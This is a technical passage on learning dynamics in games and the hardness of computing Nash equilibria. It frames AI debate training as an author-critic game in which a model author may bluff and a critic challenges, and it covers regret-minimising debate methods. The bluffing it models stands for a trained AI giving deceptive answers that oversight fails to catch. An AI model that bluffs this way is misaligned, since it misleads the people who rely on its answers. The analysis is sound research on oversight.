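When the author becomes careful, the critic stops challenging. The author then starts to bluff, so the critic starts challenging again. Irving and colleagues fear this loop in debate training. By round 19, the exploitability of the current strategies has risen from 0.5 to 1.32, while the exploitability of the average strategies is only 0.13.

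The update keeps the averages near equilibrium. When the critic challenges with probability q, being careful earns the author 3q − 1 more than bluffing. The author's odds of being careful are therefore 2 raised to the sum of 3q − 1 over all past rounds. If the critic kept challenging much more than a third of the time, those odds would become enormous, and the critic would do better to accept.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that such cycling is general for a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of very small steps. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. They proved this by tracking the players' running payoff totals. The motion of these totals preserves volume, so a region of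 starting points can't shrink to a single point, and a certain measure of distance from equilibrium never changes. Regret still falls quickly, so low regret isn't evidence that the current strategies have settled.

The players overshoot and spiral outwards when they take steps of ordinary size. In the example, one lap takes about 18 rounds and ends further from equilibrium than it began. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how multiplicative weights approaches the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability, even when the equilibrium uses all of them. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that for gradient descent in two-by-two zero-sum games, average regret still goes to zero while the strategies move away from equilibrium.

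### Averaging, optimism and regularisation

The simplest remedy is to use the averages. With neural networks, the developer would have to save copies throughout training and pick one at random for each question, because a model with averaged parameters may play nothing like the average strategy. The guarantee covers only the mixture, and some of the copies would be bad. For example, the copy of the author saved at round 16 bluffs 83% of the time.

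Arora and colleagues' analysis shows how to keep only a single copy of the author. If the critic plays a best response to the author in every round, the author from the round with the highest payoff is nearly optimal on its own. With n actions for the author and payoffs between 0 and 1, this takes about 4 ln(n)/ε² rounds for an accuracy of ε. This is difficult with language models because finding a best response would mean retraining the critic thoroughly in every round.

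Optimistic updates change the learning rule instead. The player replaces an action's latest payoff g in the update with 2g − g′, where g′ is the action's payoff in the previous round. This assumes that the latest change in payoffs will continue, which damps the overshooting. With optimistic updates and the same start and learning rate as in the table, the author is careful 67% of the time at round 19 and the critic challenges 31% of the time. The exploitability of these current strategies is 0.04.

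Optimistic methods can also be faster. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), the averages of optimistic multiplicative weights approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the rounds. Under the 1/√T bound for plain multiplicative weights, it takes a hundred times the rounds. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, achieved nearly the same speed with another algorithm and showed that no method in which the players learn separately can converge faster than 1/T.

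Earlier proofs that the current strategies converge under optimistic multiplicative weights assumed that the game has only one equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence without that assumption for a small enough constant learning rate. Like von Neumann's theorem, the result requires convex-concave payoffs, so it doesn't cover most games between neural networks.

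The theorem doesn't say how fast training converges, and convergence can be extremely slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the slowness to equilibria near the boundary. If δ is now the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action, the number of rounds needed can grow roughly like e^(1/δ). A designer who raises the penalty for a challenged bluff therefore faces a trade-off. Raising the penalty from 1 to 8 lowers δ from 1/3 to 1/10, which increases e^(1/δ) from about 20 to about 22,000.

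Lazarsfeld and colleagues also found that exploitability can be a misleading measure of progress. In every two-by-two game they covered, the exploitability of the best round so far falls at a rate of about 1/√T, however small δ is. But in some of these games, the strategies played in every round stay far from the equilibrium strategies for a long period.

Multiplicative weights already has a regulariser in its update, a term that favours spreading probability evenly, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that cycling persists whichever such term the players use. A regulariser can also be added to the payoffs. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 times the entropy of each player's strategy to that player's payoff, where entropy measures how evenly the player spreads its probabilities. This bonus pulls both players back towards even odds in every round, and if the learning rate is low enough, the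 pull overcomes the outward spiral.

The bonuses also shift the equilibrium. In the author-critic game, they raise the share of the time the author is careful from 67% to 69%, and the share of the time the critic challenges from 33% to 36%. A larger bonus would make training more stable but shift the equilibrium further. The game keeps its zero-sum structure because each bonus depends only on the player's own strategy. Subtracting the opponent's bonus from each player's payoff would make the payoffs add to zero again without changing anyone's incentives. Developers of language models often penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, which has a similar effect but pulls the model towards the reference model's behaviour.

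### Low regret in general-sum games

Multiplicative weights keeps regret low in any game, but low regret guarantees less in general-sum games. As MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) explains, low regret makes the players' joint record of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions over the players' actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Each player's own action frequencies under such a distribution form an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, but may not in other games.

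Suppose the two drivers on a narrow road each get 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash. Each may also honk, which lowers that driver's payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. If both honk in every round, keeping left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, each earns 0.9 per round. Any fixed action would earn at most 0.5 on average, so neither driver has any regret. Their record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though honking lowers both payoffs in every round and is never part of a Nash equilibrium.

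Multiplicative weights would not end up at such play, because the weight on honking shrinks relative to the weight on the same move without honking. The example shows only that low regret doesn't rule such play out. Players can rule it out by minimising a stronger kind of regret, which compares each action they played with its best replacement. Their joint play then approaches a correlated equilibrium, which still need not be a Nash equilibrium.

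A better learning rule can't close this gap in every game. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied "uncoupled" learning rules, in which each player adjusts to its own payoffs and the others' play without knowing the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds only to current play leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. More computing power would not help, because the players lack information about each other's payoffs. Rules with memory and random search can avoid this limit, but the search can take extremely long.

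Training in which each model receives only its own reward is uncoupled in this sense. In a two-player zero-sum game this restriction rules nothing out, because each player's payoffs determine its opponent's.

### Regret in games the size of a debate

In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) described debate as a game with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, too many for multiplicative weights to be useful. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a player could avoid listing its actions by getting a best response to the opponent's past play from an AI model.

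An efficient algorithm that relies on exact best responses can't, in general, avoid regret of order √N, where N is the number of actions. But if the model adds a random bonus to each action before choosing the best one, a method called follow the perturbed leader keeps regret over T rounds to order √(T ln N), and the work per round doesn't grow with N. Chen and colleagues extended this to the stronger kind of regret. Their theory treats each call to the model as a single step, so it leaves out the computation needed to find a good argument.

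They also tried adding noise to real debates. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argued for different answers to 100 reading questions, and a third copy judged them without seeing the passage. With noise added to the debaters' scores and their arguments sampled at random, the judge chose the right answer significantly more often than when the debaters were deterministic (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence for the theory, since the test was small and did not train the debaters. Hazan said the algorithm was not yet practical.

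*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) exploits the fact that most possible texts are nonsense. It assumes there is a small unknown set of r actions that give a higher payoff than any action outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm builds a list by repeatedly adding best responses, which under this assumption must come from the set. The stronger regret then grows like √(T r³ ln r), with no dependence on N. Grammatical sentences might form such a set, but good arguments probably don't, because their success depends on the reply.

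These methods treat the judge's verdicts as fixed payoffs and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead counts wrong answers while the debaters are still learning how the judge decides. In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question, a responder tries to refute the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' total regret, where the responder's regret excludes rounds it could not have won with any reply.

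Minimising worst-case losses doesn't give this protection. A perfect proposer could win every round, so every responder is equally good by that standard, even one that never refutes anything. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which such a responder lets the proposer settle on a false answer a quarter of the time, and the error then continues forever. A responder that minimises regret refutes whenever it can, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

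In another of their examples, opponents that minimise worst-case regret are wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They conclude that training with cooperating agents may be promising. But the opposed proposer fails only because it ignores verdicts that reveal the answer, as the worst-case standard allows it to. A proposer that remembered them would also make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters are also assumed to share the goal of finding the truth, and a designer who could train that goal directly would have less need for debate.

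Their results on unreliable judges apply even to cooperating debaters. If a problem takes d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, then k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k errors, those errors add close to k mistakes over a long run.

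## Why equilibria of general-sum games are hard to compute

Neither linear programming nor multiplicative weights is guaranteed to find an equilibrium of a general-sum game. In 2005 complexity theorists showed that a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria in all such games could also be used to solve every problem in the class PPAD efficiently. For some of those problems, researchers have looked for an efficient algorithm for decades without finding one.

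### Why NP-hardness is the wrong test

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by reducing satisfiability to it. For Nash equilibria, the reduction would need a fast way to turn a formula into a game, and a fast way to turn any equilibrium of that game into a solution of the formula or a correct answer that it has none.

Narahari (2012), in *Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibrium*, gives Nimrod Megiddo's argument that a reduction from satisfiability to finding a Nash equilibrium almost certainly doesn't exist. Even if the formula has no solution, the game has an equilibrium, which anyone could check and translate back into an answer about the formula. The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Nobody knows how to write such short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, and theorists think their existence is about as unlikely as P = NP.

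In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou found another way to compare such problems, by the argument that guarantees a solution. For example, if 1,001 letters go into 1,000 pigeonholes, some pigeonhole must hold at least two letters, but finding it may mean checking nearly every pigeonhole. One class of search problems is based on this argument, and another, PPAD, is based on an argument about following a path.

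### End of the Line

The problem called End of the Line concerns a network whose points are all the strings of n bits. Two short programs define its arrows. Given any point, Next returns a possible following point and Previous returns a possible preceding one. An arrow runs from u to v exactly when Next(u) = v and Previous(v) = u. Each point therefore has at most one arrow out and one arrow in, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The point 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other point with exactly one arrow.

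With three bits, the network might look like this:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001 (a loop)

The correct answers are 110, 010 and 111. An answer always exists because a walk along the arrows from 000 has to stop. There are finitely many points, and the walk can't return to an earlier one, since that point would need an extra incoming arrow.

Here the walk reaches 110 in three steps. With 100 bits, the line can pass through almost 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a computer following a billion arrows a second could take about 40 trillion years. A faster algorithm would have to use the two programs to work out where the line leads, or find an end of some other line.

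PPAD is the class of search problems that can be reduced to End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and is PPAD-hard, meaning that every problem in PPAD can be reduced to it in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The proof reduces finding an equilibrium to End of the Line, which shows that the problem is in PPAD, and reduces End of the Line to finding an equilibrium, which shows that it is PPAD-hard.

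### From games to lines

The proof of Nash's theorem relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a square to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Nash applied it to a function that moves each player towards actions that would earn more. For each action that would earn more than the player's current average payoff, the function adds the difference to that action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1.

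In the author-critic game, a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square whose coordinates are the probability that the author is careful and the probability that the critic challenges. Suppose both are 50%. Being careful earns the author 0.5, which is 0.25 above its average, so its probability of being careful moves to (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 60%. The critic's probability of challenging also moves to 60%. At the equilibrium, no action beats the player's average, so neither probability changes. At every other point, at least one probability changes, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

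Daskalakis and colleagues cut the square into tiny triangles so that they can find a fixed point by following a line. They colour each corner yellow if the function moves it up and to the right, red if roughly downwards, and blue if roughly to the left. If a triangle has corners of all three colours, the function moves them in conflicting directions. A function that changes gradually can do this to neighbouring points only where it hardly moves them, so the triangle is close to a fixed point.

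A walk through the triangles is certain to find one:

1. The function can't move a point out of the square, so there is no blue on the left side, no red on the bottom and no yellow on the top or right.
2. Treat every edge between a red corner and a yellow corner as a door. The only door into the square is on the left side, where the colour changes from yellow to red. (A small adjustment ensures that it changes only once.)
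3. If the third corner of the triangle behind the door is blue, the triangle has all three colours and the walk ends.
4. If the third corner is red or yellow, the triangle has exactly one other door, and the walk continues through it.
5. No triangle has more than two doors, so the walk can't join its own path, and it can't leave the square. It must end at a triangle with all three colours.

The triangles with doors are the points of an End of the Line network. Evaluating the function at a triangle's corners shows which triangle comes next. Larger games need more dimensions and more colours, but the argument is the same.

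Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson had published an algorithm of this kind for two-player games in 1964. At an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response. The Lemke–Howson algorithm exempts one action from this rule and starts from an artificial point at which neither player uses any action. It then moves along a line on which all the other actions satisfy the rule, until it reaches a point where the exempted action satisfies it too. This method and a similar one for fixed points inspired Papadimitriou's definition of PPAD.

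### Games that do arithmetic

To prove hardness, Daskalakis and colleagues had to turn any End of the Line network into a game whose equilibria reveal an end. They first drew the network inside a cube, where the lines can pass one another without touching. They then defined a continuous function that moves every point of the cube by a noticeable amount, except near the ends that solve the problem. A circuit can compute this function using a few kinds of simple operations, such as addition and comparison.

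The game has a player for each number in the circuit. Every player chooses between stop and go, and its probability of going represents its number. Small groups of players, called gadgets, perform the operations. Suppose players x and y go with probabilities X and Y, and we want player z to go with probability X + Y. The following payoffs let a fourth player, w, enforce this.

| Player | Payoff for stop | Payoff for go |
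|---|---|---|
| **w** | 1 if x goes, plus 1 if y goes | 1 if z goes |
| **z** | 1 if w goes | 1 if w stops |

Let Z be the probability that z goes. On average, w earns X + Y by stopping and Z by going. If Z were more than X + Y, w would always go. Then z, which earns 1 only by doing the opposite of w, would always stop, making Z zero, which can't be more than X + Y. If Z were less than X + Y, w would always stop and z would always go, so Z would be 1, which is possible only if X + Y is more than 1. So at every equilibrium, Z equals X + Y, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. With X = 0.2 and Y = 0.3, both players go half the time, and z can randomise because going and stopping earn it the same on average.

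If w earns only X by stopping, z copies x's number. If w instead earns half of X by stopping, z holds half of x's number. Comparing two numbers takes only one player, which earns X by going and Y by stopping. That player goes if X is larger and stops if Y is larger, but it may do anything if they are equal.

No gadget can avoid this fault. Suppose a comparator always went when player x went at most half the time, and always stopped otherwise. Suppose also that x copied the comparator. If x went at most half the time, both would always go, which is a contradiction. If x went more than half the time, both would always stop, which is also a contradiction. The game would therefore have no equilibrium, contrary to Nash's theorem. The proof computes the function at about 69,000 neighbouring points and averages the results. This works because the comparisons fail at only a few of the points.

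In the completed game, three players hold the coordinates of a point in the cube. Gadgets compute where the function moves that point, and the three players copy the result. At an equilibrium the point must stay almost exactly where it is, so it lies near an end of a line.

### From four players to two

This game has far too many players to write down as a payoff table. With 300 players, the table would have more than 10⁹² entries. But each player's payoff depends on only a few others, so Daskalakis and colleagues assign the players to three "lawyers". No lawyer represents two players who affect each other or who both affect a third. A lawyer with 100 clients has 200 actions, because it picks one client and chooses stop or go for that client. The payoff table for the lawyers' game has only 24 million entries. The lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which keeps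 them from favouring the clients with the best payoffs.

The first version of the proof, in 2005, needed four players. Within weeks, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng reduced the number to three, and so did Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with a different proof. Many researchers expected two-player games to be easy. Linear programming solves the zero-sum ones, and every two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, whereas some three-player games have only irrational ones. (*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for a separate class, FIXP.) The proof also had each player act for a group of players in a larger game, and it seemed to need at least three groups.

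In *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium*, Chen and Deng (2005) nevertheless proved that two players are enough. One player represents all the numbers, and the other acts for all the mediators, such as w. Addition still works because w's payoff for stopping is a sum of one term for x and another for y. A gadget that multiplied X by Y would need a payoff that depends on x and y at once, and a player who represents both can act for only one at a time. The circuit doesn't need such a gadget because it multiplies only by constants.

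Chen and Deng keep the probabilities evenly spread by adding a zero-sum side game in which the first player wins an exponentially large amount M from the second whenever they pick matching strategies. The gadgets add only amounts between 0 and 1 to these payoffs, so all of the hardness comes from a tiny departure from zero-sum play. The hardness appears only at an equally fine accuracy. If both players spread their probability evenly and ignore the gadgets, neither can gain more than 1 by switching, which is negligible compared with M.

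### Approximate equilibria

Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness only for accuracies that shrink exponentially with the size of the game. Chen, Deng and Teng extended the result to much coarser accuracies. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) uses the version in which finding an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1/r is PPAD-hard when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has r actions. In a zero-sum game with 1,000 actions for each player, multiplicative weights reaches that accuracy, ε = 0.001, in about 14 million rounds. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no method can find approximate equilibria of all general-sum games in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

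A designer might accept a fixed accuracy, such as ε = 0.1, however large the game. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that finding an equilibrium this accurate takes at most about n^(log n/ε²) steps, where n is the size of the game. As in zero-sum games, they used sampling. Roughly log(n)/ε² actions sampled from each player's equilibrium strategy usually form an approximate equilibrium, so an algorithm can check every pair of samples of that size. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows slowly with n. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it is still about 10²⁰⁷² steps, ignoring constants, which is far too many to run.

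Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some fixed accuracy, no algorithm can do much better than quasi-polynomial time if PPAD-ETH holds. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that solving End of the Line takes time exponential in the combined length of the two programs, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a similar assumption about satisfiability. AI systems refuted ETH in October 2026. The proofs came from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose proof an internal Claude model discovered. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm lowers the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n × log log n/√(log n).

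Rubinstein's result still holds because PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of this size, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. A much faster algorithm, such as one with an exponent of n^0.99, would refute PPAD-ETH too, because a formula not much longer than the two programs can express that a point is an end. The present algorithm has no practical effect either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is just exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

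Polynomial-time algorithms can reach coarser accuracies. A simple method gives ε = 1/2:

1. Pick any action i for the first player.
2. Let the second player play j, a best response to i.
3. Let k be the first player's best response to j. The first player plays i and k half the time each.

Each player's strategy is a best response half the time, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so neither player can gain more than 1/2 on average by switching strategies. Researchers have since lowered this bound to 0.3393, then to 1/3 in 2023, and to about 0.3095 in 2026, according to Deng and colleagues.

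Even the best of these guarantees is too weak for most training games. Payoffs in the author-critic game run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.3095 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.619. An author that bluffs 64% of the time and a critic that challenges a third of the time then count as an approximate equilibrium, although the author bluffs only 33% of the time in the true equilibrium.

The best known guarantees weaken as the number of players grows, with ε approaching 1, where every combination of strategies counts as an approximate equilibrium. Deng and colleagues proved, with help from AI tools, that this is unavoidable under PPAD-ETH, because for any ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. Their proof turns a small hard game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always tiny. The players could earn nearly 1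 on average by switching strategies, unless an approximate equilibrium of the small game can be recovered from the strategies they already play.

Letting some players remain dissatisfied doesn't make the problem much easier. In 2016 Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that satisfying all but a small fraction of the players is PPAD-hard in games where each player has two actions and interacts with only three others, if a conjecture called PCP for PPAD holds. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, and *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists the proof among its October results.

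A designer could instead settle for a correlated equilibrium, which linear programming can find from the payoff table of any game. But finding one also becomes hard in some games too large for a table. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2026) proves that approximating a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each player chooses a point from a flat-sided region rather than an action from a list.

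### Finding an equilibrium with a wanted property

A designer usually wants a particular equilibrium, such as one in which the author never bluffs. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a general-sum game has an equilibrium with a property like this is NP-hard. Megiddo's argument doesn't apply here, because an equilibrium with that property may not exist.

In 2003, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a single construction that covers many such properties. It starts from a formula with n variables. Each player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), and both earn n − 1 if their literals don't contradict each other. A player can also challenge a clause, which earns n if the opponent's literal is not in that clause and 0 if it is. Similar challenges for variables stop the players from leaving any variable out. Finally, a player can quit. If only one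 player quits, that player earns n − 1 and the other earns 0. If both quit, both earn almost nothing.

Both players quitting is always an equilibrium. If the formula has a solution, there is another equilibrium, in which each player names one of the n true items at random and earns n − 1. Every clause contains at least one true item, so a challenge fails at least one time in n and earns at most n × (n − 1)/n = n − 1. If the formula has no solution, every assignment of truth values leaves some clause with no true item. Challenging that clause earns n, so a player gains by switching to the challenge and the second equilibrium does not exist.

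Deciding whether this game has a second equilibrium is therefore as hard as satisfiability, and so is deciding whether some equilibrium avoids quitting, or whether one gives the players more than a trivial payoff. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) also lists finding an equilibrium that uses particular strategies as one of the NP-complete versions of the problem.

*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder requirement that is relevant to training, which is that the equilibrium have a positive index. Apart from degenerate cases, every equilibrium of a two-player game has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must pick a side, the game has three equilibria. Both keeping left and both keeping right each have index +1.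 In the third, which has index −1, each driver picks a side at random. This equilibrium is unstable because if one driver is even slightly more likely to keep left, the other does best to keep left.

Under a broad family of learning processes, an isolated equilibrium can be stable only if its index is +1. But an index of +1 doesn't guarantee stability. The author-critic game has only one equilibrium, which must therefore have index +1, yet multiplicative weights spirals away from it.

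Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for a class called PPADS. This class uses a version of End of the Line that accepts only points where a line stops. In the three-bit example, 110 and 111 would still count, but 010, where a line starts, would not. Equilibria with index +1 correspond to stopping points because the lines in the Lemke–Howson algorithm start at the artificial point or an equilibrium with index −1 and stop at an equilibrium with index +1. Every PPAD problem is also in PPADS, so finding an equilibrium that training could settle at is at least as hard as finding any equilibrium. Nobody knows whether every PPADS problem is also in PPAD.

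In almost every game, a designer can in principle reach an equilibrium with index +1 by giving the players a large entropy bonus and tracking the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. The hardness result suggests that this takes an extremely long time in some games.

### Evidence that PPAD is hard

No one has proved that PPAD contains any hard problem. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because every problem in PPAD could still be easy.

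One reason to think these equilibria are hard to compute is that many researchers have looked for fast algorithms and failed. PPAD-complete problems also arise in competitive markets, auctions and the fair division of a cake, so specialists in several fields have worked on equivalent problems without knowing it. But ETH had similar support until October 2026, so this kind of evidence deserves less weight than it did a year ago.

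Other evidence comes from lower bounds for restricted algorithms. An algorithm that can only evaluate a Brouwer function at chosen points, without looking at the program that computes it, needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case to find an approximate fixed point. According to *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, every known algorithm for the problem works this way. An algorithm that analysed the program might still be faster.

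A similar bound applies when each player knows only its own payoffs, as in most training. Deng and colleagues cite Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof that players with two actions each may have to exchange an amount of information exponential in the number of players, even to find an outcome that approximately satisfies most of them. This bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so it would hold even if P = NP.

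The strongest evidence that equilibria are hard to compute comes from cryptography. The states of a long computation form a line, because each leads to the next. But most strings are not states of the real computation, and they would add ends that are easy to find. Cryptographers therefore attach to each state a short proof that it is correct after a given number of steps, and strings without a valid proof become isolated points. Finding an end then requires either running the whole computation or forging a proof. One suitable computation is repeated squaring modulo a large number, which has no known shortcut without factoring the number.

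Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed in 2015 how to base the hardness of PPAD on cryptography, but their proof relied on a program-scrambling method that few researchers trusted at the time. Later reductions rely on more standard assumptions. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites one from 2022 that assumes the hardness of both repeated squaring and a lattice problem called learning with errors, and one from 2026 that assumes only the hardness of the short integer solution problem.

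The short integer solution problem is to find a short nonzero vector x for which Ax = 0 modulo q, given a random matrix A of whole numbers modulo q. As *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains, Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that solving random cases is at least as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. Hash functions and digital signatures rely on the problem being hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibria would give an attack on widely studied cryptography. On balance, the case for PPAD's hardness is stronger than it was before 2026, because a reduction from one well-tested problem outweighs the loss of ETH.

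### Ordinary games

The hard games in the proof encode circuits, and many games that people want to solve are much easier. Daskalakis and colleagues write in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears efficient in practice, although Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps.

Support enumeration, an even simpler method, tries different combinations of actions for the two players and solves linear equations for the probabilities that make each player's chosen actions equally good for that player. If each player has 100 actions, there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations. But both players use one action or both use two in only about 25 million of them, which a computer can check quickly. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2005 that a large two-player game with random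 payoffs very probably has an equilibrium of this kind.

Random payoffs are a poor model of a training game, however, because a designer chooses payoffs for a purpose. A better test is whether a small random change to the payoffs makes any game easy to solve, as it does for linear programs under a version of the simplex method. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that such changes almost certainly don't make Nash equilibria easy to find. If every payoff changes by at most δ, an equilibrium of the altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original with ε = 2δ. An algorithm that quickly solved the altered games would therefore quickly find approximate equilibria of the originals, at accuracies for which the problem is known to be PPAD-hard. A designer who wants a guarantee that a general-sum training game can be solved quickly has to rely on special structure in the payoffs, such as low rank.

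## How far payoffs can depart from zero-sum and stay solvable

Training games often include rewards that make them no longer zero-sum, such as a bonus for the critic or a penalty for long answers. To judge whether such a game is still easy to solve, a designer can write the first player's payoffs as A + S and the second player's as −A + T, where A is the zero-sum part and S and T are the side-payoffs each player gets on top of it. A side-payoff is shared when both players gain from the same outcome. The designer has some choice about what to count as A, but the two players' payoffs in each cell always sum to S + T.

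For example, suppose both players in the author-critic game receive an extra payoff s whenever the critic accepts a bluff. A judge who likes confident answers that nobody disputes might create this payoff by accident.

| | Critic challenges | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Author is careful** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Author bluffs** | −1, 1 | 1 + s, −1 + s |

### Games equivalent to a zero-sum game

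Two games are strategically equivalent if they have the same Nash equilibria. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, gives an equivalent game. A constant-sum game, for example, is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that after such changes to a zero-sum game, the outcomes still fall on a downward-sloping line when plotted with one player's payoff on each axis.

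A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either neither expected payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. Some textbooks treat these games as a broader class than zero-sum games. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove that they are just zero-sum games with one player's payoffs rescaled and shifted:

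1. Flip the sign of the second player's payoffs and rescale both tables to run from 0 to 1. The 1s must be in the same cells of both tables, and so must the 0s. Otherwise some change of cell would help one player without hurting the other.
2. Suppose the tables differ, and take the cell where they differ most. By mixing between a cell with a 1 and a cell with a 0, the players can give the first player exactly what it gets in that cell.
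3. The first player is then indifferent between the mixture and the cell, so the second player must be too. The tables therefore differ by the same amount at the mixture.
4. But the difference at the mixture is an average that includes a cell where the tables agree, so it must be smaller than the largest difference. This is a contradiction.

The definition of a strictly competitive game has to cover mixed strategies. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) applies it only to pure strategies, so more games qualify. Suppose the designer raises the critic's payoff for catching a bluff from 1 to 5, while the author still loses 1. Between any two cells of the payoff table, the outcome that is better for one player is still worse for the other, so the game meets the pure-strategy definition. But if the author always bluffs and the critic challenges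 half the time, the author averages 0 and the critic averages 2. When the critic accepts a careful answer, both get 0. The critic prefers the first case and the author is indifferent, so the game is not strictly competitive once mixed strategies are included.

The bounty game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game, because equivalence also allows adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what its opponent does. This leaves the player's incentives unchanged. For instance, the designer could add 1 to the critic's payoff whenever the author is careful. The critic would get this whether it challenged or accepted, so the equilibrium would not change. The bonus gives the critic no reason to keep the author honest, although it may look like a reward for doing so.

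Side-payoffs that depend only on a player's own action move the equilibrium, but the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one. If the effort of being careful lowers the author's payoff, the designer can add the same amount to the critic's payoff on paper. The critic can't influence this amount, so the equilibria stay the same, and the payoffs now add to zero. This works only if the players act without seeing each other's choices. If the critic reads the answer first, the length of its critique depends partly on the author, so a penalty for long critiques depends on both players' strategies.

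A game is strategically zero-sum if rescaling payoffs and adding terms that a player can't influence can turn it into a zero-sum game. There is a simple test:

1. Pick any two rows and two columns. In the author's payoff table, add the top-left and bottom-right payoffs and subtract the other two.
2. Do the same with the critic's payoffs.
3. The game passes if the critic's result is the same negative multiple of the author's for every choice of rows and columns.

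The test works because rescaling only multiplies each result, and terms that a player can't influence cancel out. The bounty game gives 3 for the author and −7 for the critic, so it passes. The modified author-critic game gives 3 + s and −(3 − s), so it passes if s is less than 3. At s = 1, the designer can make it zero-sum by adding 1 to the author's payoff whenever the critic challenges, doubling the critic's payoffs, and then taking 2 from the critic whenever the author bluffs. In the resulting game, the author wins 2 from the critic if the critic challenges a careful answer or accepts a bluff, and otherwise both get 0. Both players randomise evenly at equilibrium, so the author now bluffs half the time instead of a third of the time.

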